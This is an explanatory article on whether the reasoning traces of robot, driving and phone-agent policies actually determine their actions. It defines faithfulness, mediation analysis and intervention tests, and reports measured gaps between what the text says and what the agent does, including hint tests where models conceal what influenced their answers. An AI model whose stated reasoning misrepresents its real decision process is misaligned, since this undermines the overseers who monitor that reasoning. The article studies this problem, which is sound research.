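# Whether Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Determines the Actions of Vision-Language Policies, and How Consistency Training Is Used to Keep the Two Connected

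## Policies that write out reasoning before they act

A vision-language policy is a model that takes images and a written instruction and outputs actions, such as movements of a robot arm, a path for a car or taps on a phone screen. Some of these policies write a short text before each action that describes the scene, sets out a plan and names the next move. This text is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. The term "chain of thought" comes from language models, which solve many problems better when they write out intermediate steps. The policy also uses the image directly when it chooses an action, so the trace may not be the reason for that action, even though a reader would naturally assume it is.

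### From a vision-language model to a policy

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text and writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from everything before it. Developers train it on very large amounts of material from the internet, so it can name objects and follow instructions before it controls a machine. To make a policy, they train it further on recordings of a robot or a car in operation. A policy that outputs physical motion is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

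The simplest approach trains the model to output actions as text tokens. An arm's action at a given moment might be seven numbers, six for how the gripper should move and turn and one for whether it should open or close. OpenVLA, an open model for robot arms, divides the range of each number into 256 bins and assigns each bin its own token in the model's vocabulary, as Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The model learns to output the right seven tokens for a given image and instruction.

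Running a large network for every action is slow, so many policies output an action chunk, a block of consecutive actions, all at once. With h actions of d numbers each, a chunk is an h × d table. Driving models output a trajectory, the car's planned path as a list of future points. In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving VLA, the trajectory has 64 points a tenth of a second apart, each with a position and a heading. NVIDIA found that sensor noise in raw positions hurt training, so the model instead predicts 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, which standard equations of vehicle motion turn into points.

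Developers add reasoning text mainly because policies that map images straight to motion cope badly with objects and instructions unlike those in their training recordings. Zawalski and colleagues trained two policies from the same base model on the same robot recordings, one with reasoning text and one without, and tested each on a real arm in 314 trials. The tasks included unfamiliar objects and indirect requests, such as putting "the edible object" in a bowl. With the familiar camera view, the reasoning policy succeeded 66% of the time and the other 44%. With an unfamiliar view, the figures were 64% and 30%. A third policy, whose text only split the task into sub-tasks, reached 48% in both views. In the familiar view, most of the gain therefore came with text about positions and movements. The comparison doesn't show whether the arm moved better because the policy used the text it had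 just written, or because learning to write such text had improved the network.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), on Google's robot model of that name, offers an explanation for such gains. An instruction such as sorting clothes is far removed from motor commands. In its "thinking" mode, the model first turns the instruction into a short-range step, such as moving the gripper left towards the clothes, and then turns that step into motion. The first conversion draws on what the vision-language model has already learned, and the second is simpler to learn.

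The other attraction is that people can read the text. When Zawalski and colleagues' robot failed to pick up a screwdriver, they could see a likely cause in its trace, where it had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver. They could also correct a faulty trace in plain language, and success on their hardest tasks rose when they did. NVIDIA hopes to use the text for safety monitoring at run time and as a source of extra training signals. Anyone who monitors or edits the text relies on the action to follow it, so these uses need more than a trace that improves average performance.

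### One control step, from image to motion

Zawalski and colleagues call their design embodied chain-of-thought reasoning, "embodied" because much of the text concerns the robot's body and surroundings. Suppose the instruction is to put a carrot in a red bowl and the gripper already holds the carrot. The image and the instruction enter the network, and the model writes these fields in a fixed order:

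- TASK: the instruction in the model's own wording.
- PLAN: the whole job as steps (move to the carrot, grasp it, move to the bowl, release it).
- SUBTASK: the step that is due now, with a brief reason. The robot has the carrot, so the step is to move to the bowl.
- MOVE: a low-level direction, also with a reason. The bowl is to the right, so move right.
- GRIPPER: the pixel position of the gripper in the image.
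- OBJECTS: the names of the objects in the scene and the pixel coordinates of a box around each.

The seven action tokens follow immediately. The controller turns them into motion, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle starts again.

No robot recording came with such text, so the researchers generated it afterwards with other models. An object detector supplied the boxes. A script chose each MOVE label from 729 templates, based on where the robot went over the next four time steps. Google's Gemini 1.0 then received the instruction, a scene description and these movement labels, and wrote a plan and sub-tasks to fit. The procedure covered more than 2.5 million time steps and took seven days. The text in the training data therefore matches the action because it was written to fit motion that had already been recorded. A model that imitates such data can learn to produce matching pairs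 without learning to compute the action from the text.

Generating the text also slows the policy down. Each step needs about 350 tokens instead of 7, and Bai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning VLA*, note that policies with long traces may run at fewer than five control steps a second, or only about one. Zawalski and colleagues reduced the delay by holding the high-level parts of the trace fixed for five steps at a time. In a small test of 25 trials, this ran 24% faster with no loss of success.

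*OneTwoVLA* (Lin, Nai and colleagues, 2025) goes further with a model that outputs one of two special tokens at each step, to start either a passage of reasoning or an action. The model has learned to reason only at key moments, such as the end of a sub-task or after a failed grasp. At other times, it produces action chunks from its latest reasoning, the current images and the robot's joint state. Both shortcuts combine old reasoning with new images. If the scene has changed since the reasoning was written, a policy that ignores the reasoning may do better than one that follows it.

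### The equation, and the way around the text

Let o stand for the observation (images, instruction, the machine's own state), z for the reasoning trace and a for the action. A policy π that writes before it acts has the form

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

The model first samples a reasoning trace z from π(z | o), where o is the observation, and then samples an action a from π(a | z, o). *DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a robot model built around this split and gives the usual argument for it. The pretrained model already has most of the knowledge it needs to produce the trace, and predicting the action from the trace and the observation should be easier to learn than predicting it from the observation alone, because a plan narrows down which of many possible motions the instruction calls for.

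The equation, though, is only the chain rule of probability, so it holds for every policy that outputs a text and an action, including one whose text is irrelevant to its action. For such a policy, π(a | z, o) = π(a | o) for every text z. This is possible because the second factor is also conditioned on the observation o, which can affect the action directly, bypassing the text, as well as through it.

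A designer could close the bypass by removing o, leaving π(a | z), so that the action depended only on the text. Hardly anyone does this for fine motor control, because words are too coarse. "Move right" does not specify how many centimetres, or how to tilt the gripper around the rim of a bowl. *ACoT-VLA* makes the same criticism of language as a guide for robots in general. The action therefore needs the image for precision, and once it has the image it may need little else. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that their model could predict one plan and then deviate from it when choosing the action, although they found that traces often correlated strongly with what the robot did. One would expect this correlation even if the trace did not influence the action, since the same image produces both.

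### How the text reaches the action

The equation does not specify how the reasoning text is connected to the action, and this connection differs a good deal between policies. It limits how much a change to the text could affect the action.

In embodied chain-of-thought, the model generates its reasoning and actions as one sequence of tokens. It computes each action token by attention, which takes a weighted mix of information from all earlier positions, which hold the image, the instruction and the reasoning trace. Any edit to the trace therefore changes the input to the action, though training determines how much weight the trace carries. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoVLA, a driving model that works the same way with a vocabulary of motion tokens.

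Yin and colleagues use one decoder but switch its mode of attention between text and action. While the model writes text, each token can draw only on earlier ones (causal attention). The model then produces all the numbers in an action chunk in parallel, and each can draw on the others (bidirectional attention). They argue that a sentence unfolds in order, whereas the parts of a motor command belong together. When they instead added reasoning to a model that writes its actions token by token, average success on a simulated benchmark fell from 85.5% to 81.3% and the delay quadrupled. The hybrid decoder changes how the action is produced, but the text and the image remain side by side as inputs, so the model can still bypass the text when it acts.

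Alpamayo hands the motion to a separate network, the action expert. As the vision-language backbone processes a sequence, it stores a pair of vectors, called a key and a value, for every token at every layer, and later computations can draw on this store (the KV cache). According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each layer of the expert attends to the full cache of the matching backbone layer, which covers the images, the car's recent motion, the prompt and the reasoning. The expert starts from random noise and refines it into a trajectory, a technique related to the diffusion models that generate pictures. With v as the correction that the expert predicts, NVIDIA's default is ten small steps of the form

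a ← a + 0.1 · v(a, o, z)

and both o and z appear in every one of them. The standing prompt asks for the reasoning first and the trajectory afterwards, as *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) records, but that order guarantees only that the text is available in time.

The backbone processes the image before it writes the trace, so the cached states for the trace contain much information about the image, but those for the image contain none about the trace. In a test of this design, an expert that draws heavily on the trace's positions may therefore be using visual information stored there rather than the meaning of the words. NVIDIA also blocks the expert's training signal from flowing back into the backbone, so at that stage the backbone does not learn to write more useful text from errors in the final trajectory. Alpamayo 2 Super,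 released in August 2026, still uses the split design, with a backbone of 32 billion parameters and an action expert of 2.3 billion, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *账号仅更新三条！黄仁勋亲自站台* (2026).

ORION, another driving model, squeezes everything through a single point. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, set out its control step as four rounds. The language model describes the scene, lists the critical objects and reasons about what to do, each time adding its answer to its own input; the fourth round is for planning. In that round Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who built the model and present it in *ORION*, add a special planning token. The network's internal state at this token, a list of 4,096 numbers according to *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026), goes to a separate planner, which turns it into a trajectory. Writing s for that state:

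s ~ p(s | o, z), then a ~ p(a | s)

The planner receives neither the text nor the image. The text can affect the car only through what the language model encodes in s, and the model can equally well compute s from the image alone. The text can therefore still be bypassed, but this now happens inside the language model, where it is harder to see.

In the most disconnected designs, the planner receives no input from the reasoning trace. Manalu and colleagues place OmniDrive in this group and left it out of their experiments because editing its text could not change its trajectory. Fu and colleagues, however, describe OmniDrive as writing its trajectory as text, which would put reasoning and action in a single stream, so the classification probably depends on the version. Even when the planner receives nothing from the trace, text and motion may often agree because both are based on the same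 scene.

Some policies reason without writing anything. A model may generate an image of the goal before it moves or, in Zhong and colleagues' design, a rough draft of the motion. Bai and colleagues begin training with written reasoning and gradually replace the words with internal vectors, until no text remains when the robot runs. They report up to 90% less delay than with written traces. They argue that reasoning helps because of its intermediate structure, not because it is in natural language. They may well be right, but removing the text also removes a benefit of written reasoning, which is that a person can check it.

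### Training methods and scores

Nearly all these policies begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate recorded examples. Each example contains an observation, a trace and an action, and the training loss is lower the more probable the model makes the recorded trace and action:

loss = −log π(z | o) − log π(a | z, o)

The first loss term rewards fluent, typical traces, and the second rewards accurate actions. Neither measures whether the action depends on the trace. If the image alone is enough to predict the recorded action, the model can lower both terms without using the trace to choose the action.

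Reinforcement learning replaces imitation with trial and error. The model produces its own traces and actions, a reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The method that recurs in this field is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It draws several attempts at the same prompt and scores each against the others. In the version that Yin and colleagues use, an attempt with reward r has the advantage

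A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If two robot attempts out of eight succeed, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the attempts provide no training signal. All text and motion tokens in an attempt share the same advantage, so a reasoning trace gets full credit for a success even if it played no part in it. A reward can also score the text itself, as NVIDIA's reward for Alpamayo does.

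Reinforcement learning alone can push a model toward nonsensical text if that text earns more reward. Developers therefore usually add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, typically the one that SFT produced. A heavy penalty preserves the tendencies learned in SFT, including any tendency to ignore the written reasoning.

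Driving studies commonly measure average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between matching points on two trajectories. Usually one trajectory is the path a human driver took, and a lower ADE is better. Policies often propose several paths, and minADE counts only the one with the lowest error. On a set of difficult scenes, NVIDIA's smallest model had a six-second minADE of 0.868 metres when trained with reasoning and 0.994 metres without. Manalu and colleagues use ADE to compare two trajectories from one model, before and after an edit to its text. In that case, a larger ADE means that the edit changed the trajectory more, but it doesn't show which path was better. Both uses are open-loop, meaning that the car never follows the predicted path. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the path, so every later image depends on what the policy did earlier.

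The usual benchmark for robot arms is LIBERO, a simulated set of tabletop tasks in four suites. Three vary the objects, their spatial arrangement or the goal, and the fourth has longer tasks. The score is the percentage of attempts that succeed. Zhong and colleagues report an average of 98.5%, which leaves little room to tell good policies apart, and researchers now often add LIBERO-Plus, which perturbs the same kind of task to test robustness. Comparing scores across papers also requires care, because results for the same policy can differ. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, averages 90.3% on LIBERO in Yin and colleagues' table and 97.1% in Zhong and colleagues', a wider gap than many of the improvements reported in this field.

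## What it means for reasoning to determine an action

A LIBERO success rate or an average displacement error measures how well a policy acts but doesn't show whether its reasoning determined the action. People who ask whether it did often mean different things. They may want to know whether the policy did what its text said it would do, whether it did so because of the text, whether the text is true, or only whether reasoning improved the policy's performance. A policy can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

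### Five properties and how they come apart

As before, o is the observation, z is the reasoning trace and a is the action. Let m(a) be the meta-action, a coarse label for the motion, such as "yield" or "turn right". Let do(z = z′) be an intervention in which a researcher replaces the trace the policy would have produced with the text z′ in the policy's context, and changes nothing else.

Agreement means that m(a) is the manoeuvre announced in z, whatever caused it. Anyone with a log can check it. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, trained policies to output the action first and an explanation afterwards, an order they call decide-then-explain:

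π(a, z | o) = π(a | o) · π(z | a, o)

Text generated after an action cannot have influenced it, but it can still describe the action perfectly. Suppose a car stops at a red light and then generates the explanation that it is stopping for a pedestrian, when there is no pedestrian. The text agrees with the car's motion even though it misdescribes the scene and had no influence on the stop.

Content dependence means that p(a | do(z = z′), o) differs from p(a | do(z = z), o) when z′ has a different meaning from z, and that the action shifts in the way z′ specifies. A rewording with the same meaning should not change the action. For example, a car might slow from 50 to 40 km/h when a researcher changes "continue" to "stop" in its reasoning, while the image determines the rest of its motion. The text affects the action, but the car doesn't stop, so agreement fails. If the road is clear, the edited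 text is also false and the slowing is unnecessary.

Reasoning is functional if including it, in training or in use, makes a policy perform better than a comparable policy without it. A developer could train a policy on reasoning text and then switch the text off when the robot runs. If the benefit remains, the reasoning was functional, even though the running policy produces no reasoning for the action to match or depend on. This is a realistic possibility, since Lin and colleagues found that their decide-then-explain policies did better than policies without reasoning text in both driving and robot manipulation.

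Grounding means that the statements in z are true of the scene in o. A statement such as "There is a van on the left" may be true in every frame and still not name a manoeuvre or affect the steering.

Reasoning is faithful when it reflects the process that produced the action, which means the policy computes the action through the reasoning. Faithful reasoning is always content-dependent, but it can lack the other three properties. Suppose a car mistakes a shadow for a fallen branch, writes "brake gently", and brakes hard because of those words. The trace gives the real reason for the braking, even though there was no branch, the braking helped nobody, and the car didn't brake gently.

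### The chain from scene to motion

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, turn the idea of faithful reasoning into a condition on the policy's causal structure. They divide a driving trace into a scene description z₁, a justification for the next move z₂, and a meta-action z₃. The meta-action has one part for speed and following distance and another for steering. For these pieces, the earlier equation for a policy that writes before it acts becomes:

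π(a, z | o) = π(z₁ | o) · π(z₂ | z₁, o) · π(z₃ | z₁, z₂, o) · π(a | z₁, z₂, z₃, o)

A faithful policy, on their account, obeys a much sparser equation:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

Each item in the sequence o → z₁ → z₂ → z₃ → a now depends only on the one immediately before it, so the sequence is a first-order Markov chain.

They then define mechanistic faithfulness by intervention. The steps of the trace must be causal mediators, meaning that the scene's influence on the action passes through them. For a trace of K steps, any step k and any substitute text z′ₖ,

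p(a | do(zₖ = z′ₖ), o, earlier steps) = E[ p(a | z_K) ]

where the average E runs over the later steps that the policy would generate from z′ₖ. In other words, if a researcher overwrites one step and lets the policy finish the trace from there, the actions must be those that the new text leads to, whatever the image shows. Foutter and colleagues give the example of changing "lane keeping" to "turn right". The car must then turn right, and no residual channel may let the image restore the original choice.

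The do() matters here because, as the survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns, holding a mediator fixed differs from selecting cases in which it happens to have the same value, and confusing the two can reverse a conclusion. In a driving log, nearly all the traces that read "brake" come from scenes with something to brake for, so comparing them with the traces that read "continue" compares the scenes as much as the texts.

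Interventions of this kind are generally impractical to optimise directly, so Foutter and colleagues look for a sign of faithfulness in ordinary output. Let R(u, v) equal 1 if v is consistent in meaning with an earlier item u, and 0 otherwise. They check five pairs and multiply the results:

F = R(o, z₁) · R(z₁, z₂) · R(z₂, z₃) · R(z₃, a) · R(z₂, a)

The last pair skips a link to catch a trajectory that fits the label "yield" but not the reason given for yielding. According to their Proposition 1, if R never errs and the policy is mechanistically faithful, then E[F] = 1, so every trace passes every check. The proof sketch argues that neighbouring items are consistent because a faithful policy generates each item from its immediate predecessor. Items further apart are also consistent, because information can only have travelled between them along the chain. All five checks therefore equal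 one, and so does their product, F.

This argument wrongly treats "generated from" as "consistent with". A policy with poor vision could follow the chain exactly and still write "clear road" when the road is blocked. Every later step would follow from that text, so the causal condition would hold, but R(o, z₁) would be 0. The proposition therefore also needs the premise that each link works correctly. Without it, a failed check may result from bad perception or bad control in a policy that has no bypass.

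Consistent traces do not imply that the reasoning determines the action, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. A policy could work out a manoeuvre from the image, write a fitting description, justification and label, and then compute its trajectory from the image again, without using the text. It would pass all five checks in every scene, so E[F] = 1, but if we replaced "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car would still stay in its lane. Rewarding consistency in training, which is how the researchers use F, therefore cannot by itself remove such a bypass.

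Consistency and causal dependence can still increase or decrease together. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) studies small transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained on a synthetic task with a single reasoning step. When the training data had little noise, the models wrote consistent chains of thought, and editing those chains changed their solutions. Once noise in the reasoning passed a threshold, the chains became inconsistent and edits barely changed the solutions. A driving policy can also use a camera image to choose its actions, so those actions could plausibly stop depending on its reasoning but remain consistent with it.

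### Must a faithful policy ignore the image?

Taken literally, the factor p(a | z₃) leaves out the image that the final step needs for precision, but Foutter and colleagues' own formulation of a reasoning policy keeps o as an input to the action. They call the Markov assumption strong and defend it partly by saying that it lets them check each link separately.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose a similar condition for language models. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they require three things:

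- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the text largely fixes the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Here I is mutual information, so once the text is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer.
- Necessity: changing C changes A.

They point out that these are logically independent. For instance, a chain can be sufficient without being necessary if it contains the right answer but the model took the answer straight from the prompt. Completeness is the counterpart of the Markov assumption. It is reasonable to require completeness in arithmetic, where a full worked solution contains the number, but not in a sentence about turning right.

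Even for language models, it is disputed whether written reasoning must mention every factor that influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a written account has to compress a computation spread across the network, and that omitting a factor makes the account incomplete, which is a lesser fault than being unfaithful. They criticize a popular test in which researchers add a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" and class the model's reasoning as unfaithful if it switches to B without mentioning the professor. Three small models failed at least 80% of the time. When Zaman and Srivastava drew more samples, the chance that at least one trace mentioned the professor approached 0.9 within 16 attempts for one model, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. The chance of a mention hardly increased with more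 samples when the hint was hidden in metadata or formatting, so incompleteness can't explain every failure. The program they used to detect mentions was also inaccurate, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, although two of their comparisons held up on traces that contained none of the hint's words.

For physical action, a weaker condition seems more sensible, one that applies the Markov assumption only to what the text purports to decide:

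p(m(a) | do(z = z′), o) = p(m(a) | do(z = z′))

for every scene in which the manoeuvre in z′ is possible. The image may then shape how the car turns right, but not whether it does. A trace that omits the kerb is merely incomplete, while a policy that reads "turn right" and goes straight on because of the image is unfaithful.

Even this version has a drawback when a policy reuses an old trace. A car that brakes for a child who has just stepped into the road, although its trace still reads "continue", is less faithful to its trace but much safer. Designers may reasonably want the current image to be able to override the trace, at least until the policy can write a new one.

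### How much of the effect passes through the text

Mediation analysis separately measures how much a cause affects an outcome directly and how much it does so through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies it to language models, with the problem as the cause, the reasoning chain as the mediator and the answer as the outcome. Applying it to a driving model requires only four probabilities.

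Suppose a policy always writes "brake" when there is an obstacle and "continue" when the road is clear. Policy A below is the main example, and policies B and C are for comparison. The last three columns give the probability that the car brakes.

| Scene | Text | Found in ordinary logs | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | "brake" | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Obstacle | "continue" | Never | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
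| Clear | "brake" | Never | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Clear | "continue" | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In policy A, text and action agree 90% of the time, however often obstacles appear. When there is an obstacle, the text reads "brake" and the car brakes with probability 0.9. When the road is clear, the text reads "continue" and the car continues with probability 0.9.

Write Y(scene, text) for the probability of braking. With the standard definitions in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), policy A has:

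- Total effect of the obstacle: Y(obstacle, "brake") − Y(clear, "continue") = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8
- Natural direct effect, with the text held at what the policy writes on a clear road: Y(obstacle, "continue") − Y(clear, "continue") = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7
- Natural indirect effect, with the obstacle present and only the text changed: Y(obstacle, "brake") − Y(obstacle, "continue") = 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1

One eighth of the total effect (0.1 of 0.8) passes through the text. If a supervisor spots a hazard the camera missed and changes "continue" to "brake", the chance of braking rises only from 0.1 to 0.2.

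Policy B has the same total effect and the same 90% agreement, but 0.7 of the effect passes through the text and 0.1 bypasses it. The two policies differ only in the two mixed rows, which never appear in logs of ordinary operation, so collecting more logs would not distinguish them. In medicine, these mixed cases are hypothetical, because nobody can give a patient a treatment together with the bodily response that would occur without it. But if a policy reads its own trace, a researcher can create them by substituting the other text and running the model again.

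The share of the effect that passes through the text may have no single value, as policy C shows by braking only if scene and text both call for it. Changing the text moves its probability of braking by 0.8 when an obstacle is present and by 0 on a clear road. Zaman and Srivastava measure the indirect effect with the original input in place, which corresponds here to the clear road. For policy C, that choice makes the direct and indirect effects both 0, although the total effect is 0.8. Researchers who test edited text should therefore report which scenes they used and preferably test the edit in both directions.

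### Clumsy execution, vague text and forced moves

Some ordinary situations are hard to sort even with exact definitions.

A robot might write "move left and grasp the cup", then move left and knock the cup over. The direction matches the text but the grasp doesn't, so whether the two agree depends on how finely one compares them. The failure is no reason to call the trace unfaithful, because the plan may have determined the motion and the robot may have carried it out badly. Changing the text is a better test than looking at the outcome. If a researcher changes "left" to "right" and the arm moves right, however clumsily, the action depends on the text. Even so, Foutter and colleagues' check on the pair (z₃, a) could well mark the original attempt as inconsistent.

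Vague text causes the opposite problem. "Proceed with caution" fits almost any slow trajectory, so it easily produces high agreement. It lacks what Jia and colleagues call sufficiency, because it leaves much uncertainty about the action. It is also nearly useless for an intervention, because it is unclear what motion its opposite should produce. A policy trained only for agreement could raise its score by writing more vaguely, so a fair measure has to require text that rules out some actions.

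Editing the trace may change nothing when the scene alone settles the action, such as a table with one object on it or a lane with a wall across the end, even if the policy normally relies on its reasoning. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) analyse the same problem in mathematical reasoning in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*. In their "and" case, a step and its context jointly produce the answer, so corrupting the step changes the answer. In their "or" case, either one is enough, so corrupting the step has no effect although the step may have contributed. They therefore test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact (necessity) and once with those steps also corrupted (sufficiency), and average the sizes of the two effects. On a set of mathematics problems, over 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large 2026 model, scored close to zero on this combined measure.

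For a robot, the equivalent would be to blur or mask the image and see whether the text then steers the arm. This would show that the policy can use the text, but would not quite prove that it did so when the image was clear. Choosing scenes with more than one option, such as two cups within reach, avoids this problem because the text can affect the action without the image being degraded. Consistent with this, *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports that corrupted reasoning hurts robot performance most on tasks where language alone determines the goal.

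### Tests inherited from language models

Most experiments on policies adapt tests that Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, devised for text-only models. There are four:

- Early answering: cut the reasoning off partway and ask for the answer at once. If the answer is already the final one, the remaining text probably had no influence on it.
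- Inserted mistakes: replace one sentence with a false version, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.
- Filler: replace the reasoning with rows of dots, to find out whether the model benefits merely from having more tokens over which to compute.
- Paraphrase: reword the reasoning, in case the phrasing carries information that a human reader would miss.

The tests used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on elementary science questions. Filler text did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, so the benefit seemed to come from the content. The model did not always rely most on its reasoning where the reasoning helped most. On a logic benchmark, it relied heavily on its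 reasoning but gained only about one percentage point in accuracy. On a sentence-completion benchmark, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on four benchmarks where it helped.

Lanham and colleagues were cautious about what their tests proved. They could not observe the model's internal process independently, and they designed each test to rule out one way the reasoning could be unfaithful. They also noted that reasoning written after the conclusion was inevitable could still, in principle, correctly describe how the model reached it. The mistake test is also ambiguous, because the model continues writing after the error and may correct it. The answer then stays the same even though the model has processed all of the reasoning.

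Later work has criticised these tests. As a shortcut, Lanham and colleagues had compared models of different sizes by how often each gave the same answer with and without reasoning, and had found larger models less faithful on most tasks. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three other model families. Some small models favoured particular answer letters regardless of the question. After correcting for this bias, the researchers found that the unfaithfulness score tracked accuracy closely (R² = 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit). A model that can answer correctly without reasoning will give the same answer with it, much as a robot with one object in front of it will reach for that object whether or not it reasons first.

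Testing a measure of faithfulness requires explanations whose faithfulness is already known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such explanations by editing the facts stored in a model. In one version the capital of France is Berlin, and in another it is London. Both versions answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so an explanation that is faithful for one is unfaithful for the other. A good measure should score the faithful explanation higher, and guessing would pick it half the time. Across four tasks and two models, none of the seven measures consistently beat guessing. Paraphrase did best, with a significant advantage in five of eight comparisons. Early answering picked correctly between 29% and 75% of the time, perhaps because the model reacts to how unusual a truncated explanation is as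 input. These results depend on the edits, which worked poorly in one of the four tasks.

Newer measures also have problems. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions with planted hints. One acknowledged the hint in 89% of cases and the other in 54%. To measure how necessary the reasoning was, they blocked access to it and recorded how far the answer probabilities moved. This measure ranked the two models in the wrong order. Measures based on gradients, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes at each token, ranked them as expected. However, the expected ranking was based on whether the model mentioned the hint, a criterion that Zaman and Srivastava reject.

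*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) concludes that without knowledge of a model's actual reasoning, there is no gold standard, only proxies. These proxies are not interchangeable. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examines training a model to do well on one proxy and warns that the gains may not carry over to measures of another type.

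Experiments on policies have an advantage over this literature because researchers can stage the scene and measure the motion in centimetres. But the problem of strange input is worse in these experiments. Text that contradicts the image is unusual, and the conflict may cause a policy to falter even if the policy hasn't followed the new meaning. A drop in success after an edit is therefore weaker evidence that the action depends on the text's content than an arm moving to the object named in the edited text. Lin and colleagues add random and irrelevant traces as controls, to separate the effect of meaning from the effect of inserting other words.

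## Measuring whether actions match the stated step

Agreement is the easiest of these properties to measure, and it is simplest to measure in phone agents. A phone agent receives an instruction and a screenshot, writes a short thought, and outputs one action from a small set, such as clicking a point, scrolling, typing, pressing the back key or stopping. Checking whether a scroll matches "I should scroll down" is much easier than checking whether six seconds of driving matches "proceed with caution".

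### Two scores and four outcomes

In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) scored the text and the action separately against the correct action, which their benchmarks supply for every screenshot. "Exact match" is 1 if the agent's action has the same type and details as the correct one, with some tolerance for clicks (in one example, a click about 50 pixels off still passes). "Ground-truth alignment" applies the same rule to the action that the text implies. To find that action, the researchers gave an evaluator model the text, the screenshot and the history, and took the evaluator's most probable action. The evaluator needs the screenshot because a phrase like "click the confirm button below" doesn't specify a location.

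Crossing the two scores gives four outcomes. These are the shares for GUI-Owl-7B, an open phone agent with 7 billion parameters, on a benchmark called AndroidControl:

| | Action right | Action wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text implies the right action | 60.5% | 12.3% (execution gap) |
| Text implies a wrong action | 4.7% (reasoning gap) | 22.5% |

An execution gap may only reflect imprecise control, as when the text names the right button but the click lands beside it. A reasoning gap is more suspicious because the agent acts correctly even though its text describes a different action, which suggests that it probably took the answer from the screenshot. Dong and colleagues attribute reasoning gaps to shortcuts that models learn when they imitate recorded actions.

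The four outcomes don't fully measure agreement between text and action. When both are wrong, they may be wrong in the same way or in different ways, and the table doesn't separate these cases. GUI-Owl-7B's text and action therefore differed on at least 17% of steps (the two gaps combined), and on as many as 40% if they also differed whenever both were wrong.

### The size of the gaps

Dong and colleagues tested six models on AITZ (4,724 steps), CAGUI (4,516 steps in Chinese apps) and AndroidControl (10,161 steps). Each entry gives the execution gap, then the reasoning gap, both as percentages of all steps.

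| Model | AITZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.5 / 9.4 | 2.3 / 8.1 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 7.7 / 9.4 | 9.1 / 2.6 | 9.2 / 2.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 8.5 / 10.6 | 10.4 / 2.4 | 9.2 / 2.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.9 / 4.7 | 15.3 / 2.1 | 5.5 / 5.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.3 / 5.1 | 21.8 / 2.9 | 12.3 / 4.7 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.2 / 5.8 | 18.3 / 2.6 | 10.4 / 6.2 |

The execution gap is the larger of the two in 14 of the 18 combinations. This suggests that phone agents more often fail to carry out a correct plan than succeed despite an incorrect one.

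The effect of model size is less clear than Dong and colleagues suggest. They compared UI-TARS models with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters on AndroidControl and found that both gaps shrank as the models grew. But they also reported an execution gap above 10% for the largest models, which is hard to reconcile with that trend because their own results show 9.2% for the 7-billion versions. For GUI-Owl, increasing the size from 7 to 32 billion parameters reduced the sum of the two gaps from 24.6% to 20.9% on CAGUI, hardly changed it on AndroidControl, and increased it from 15.4% to 18.0% on AITZ.

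### Who decides what the text implies

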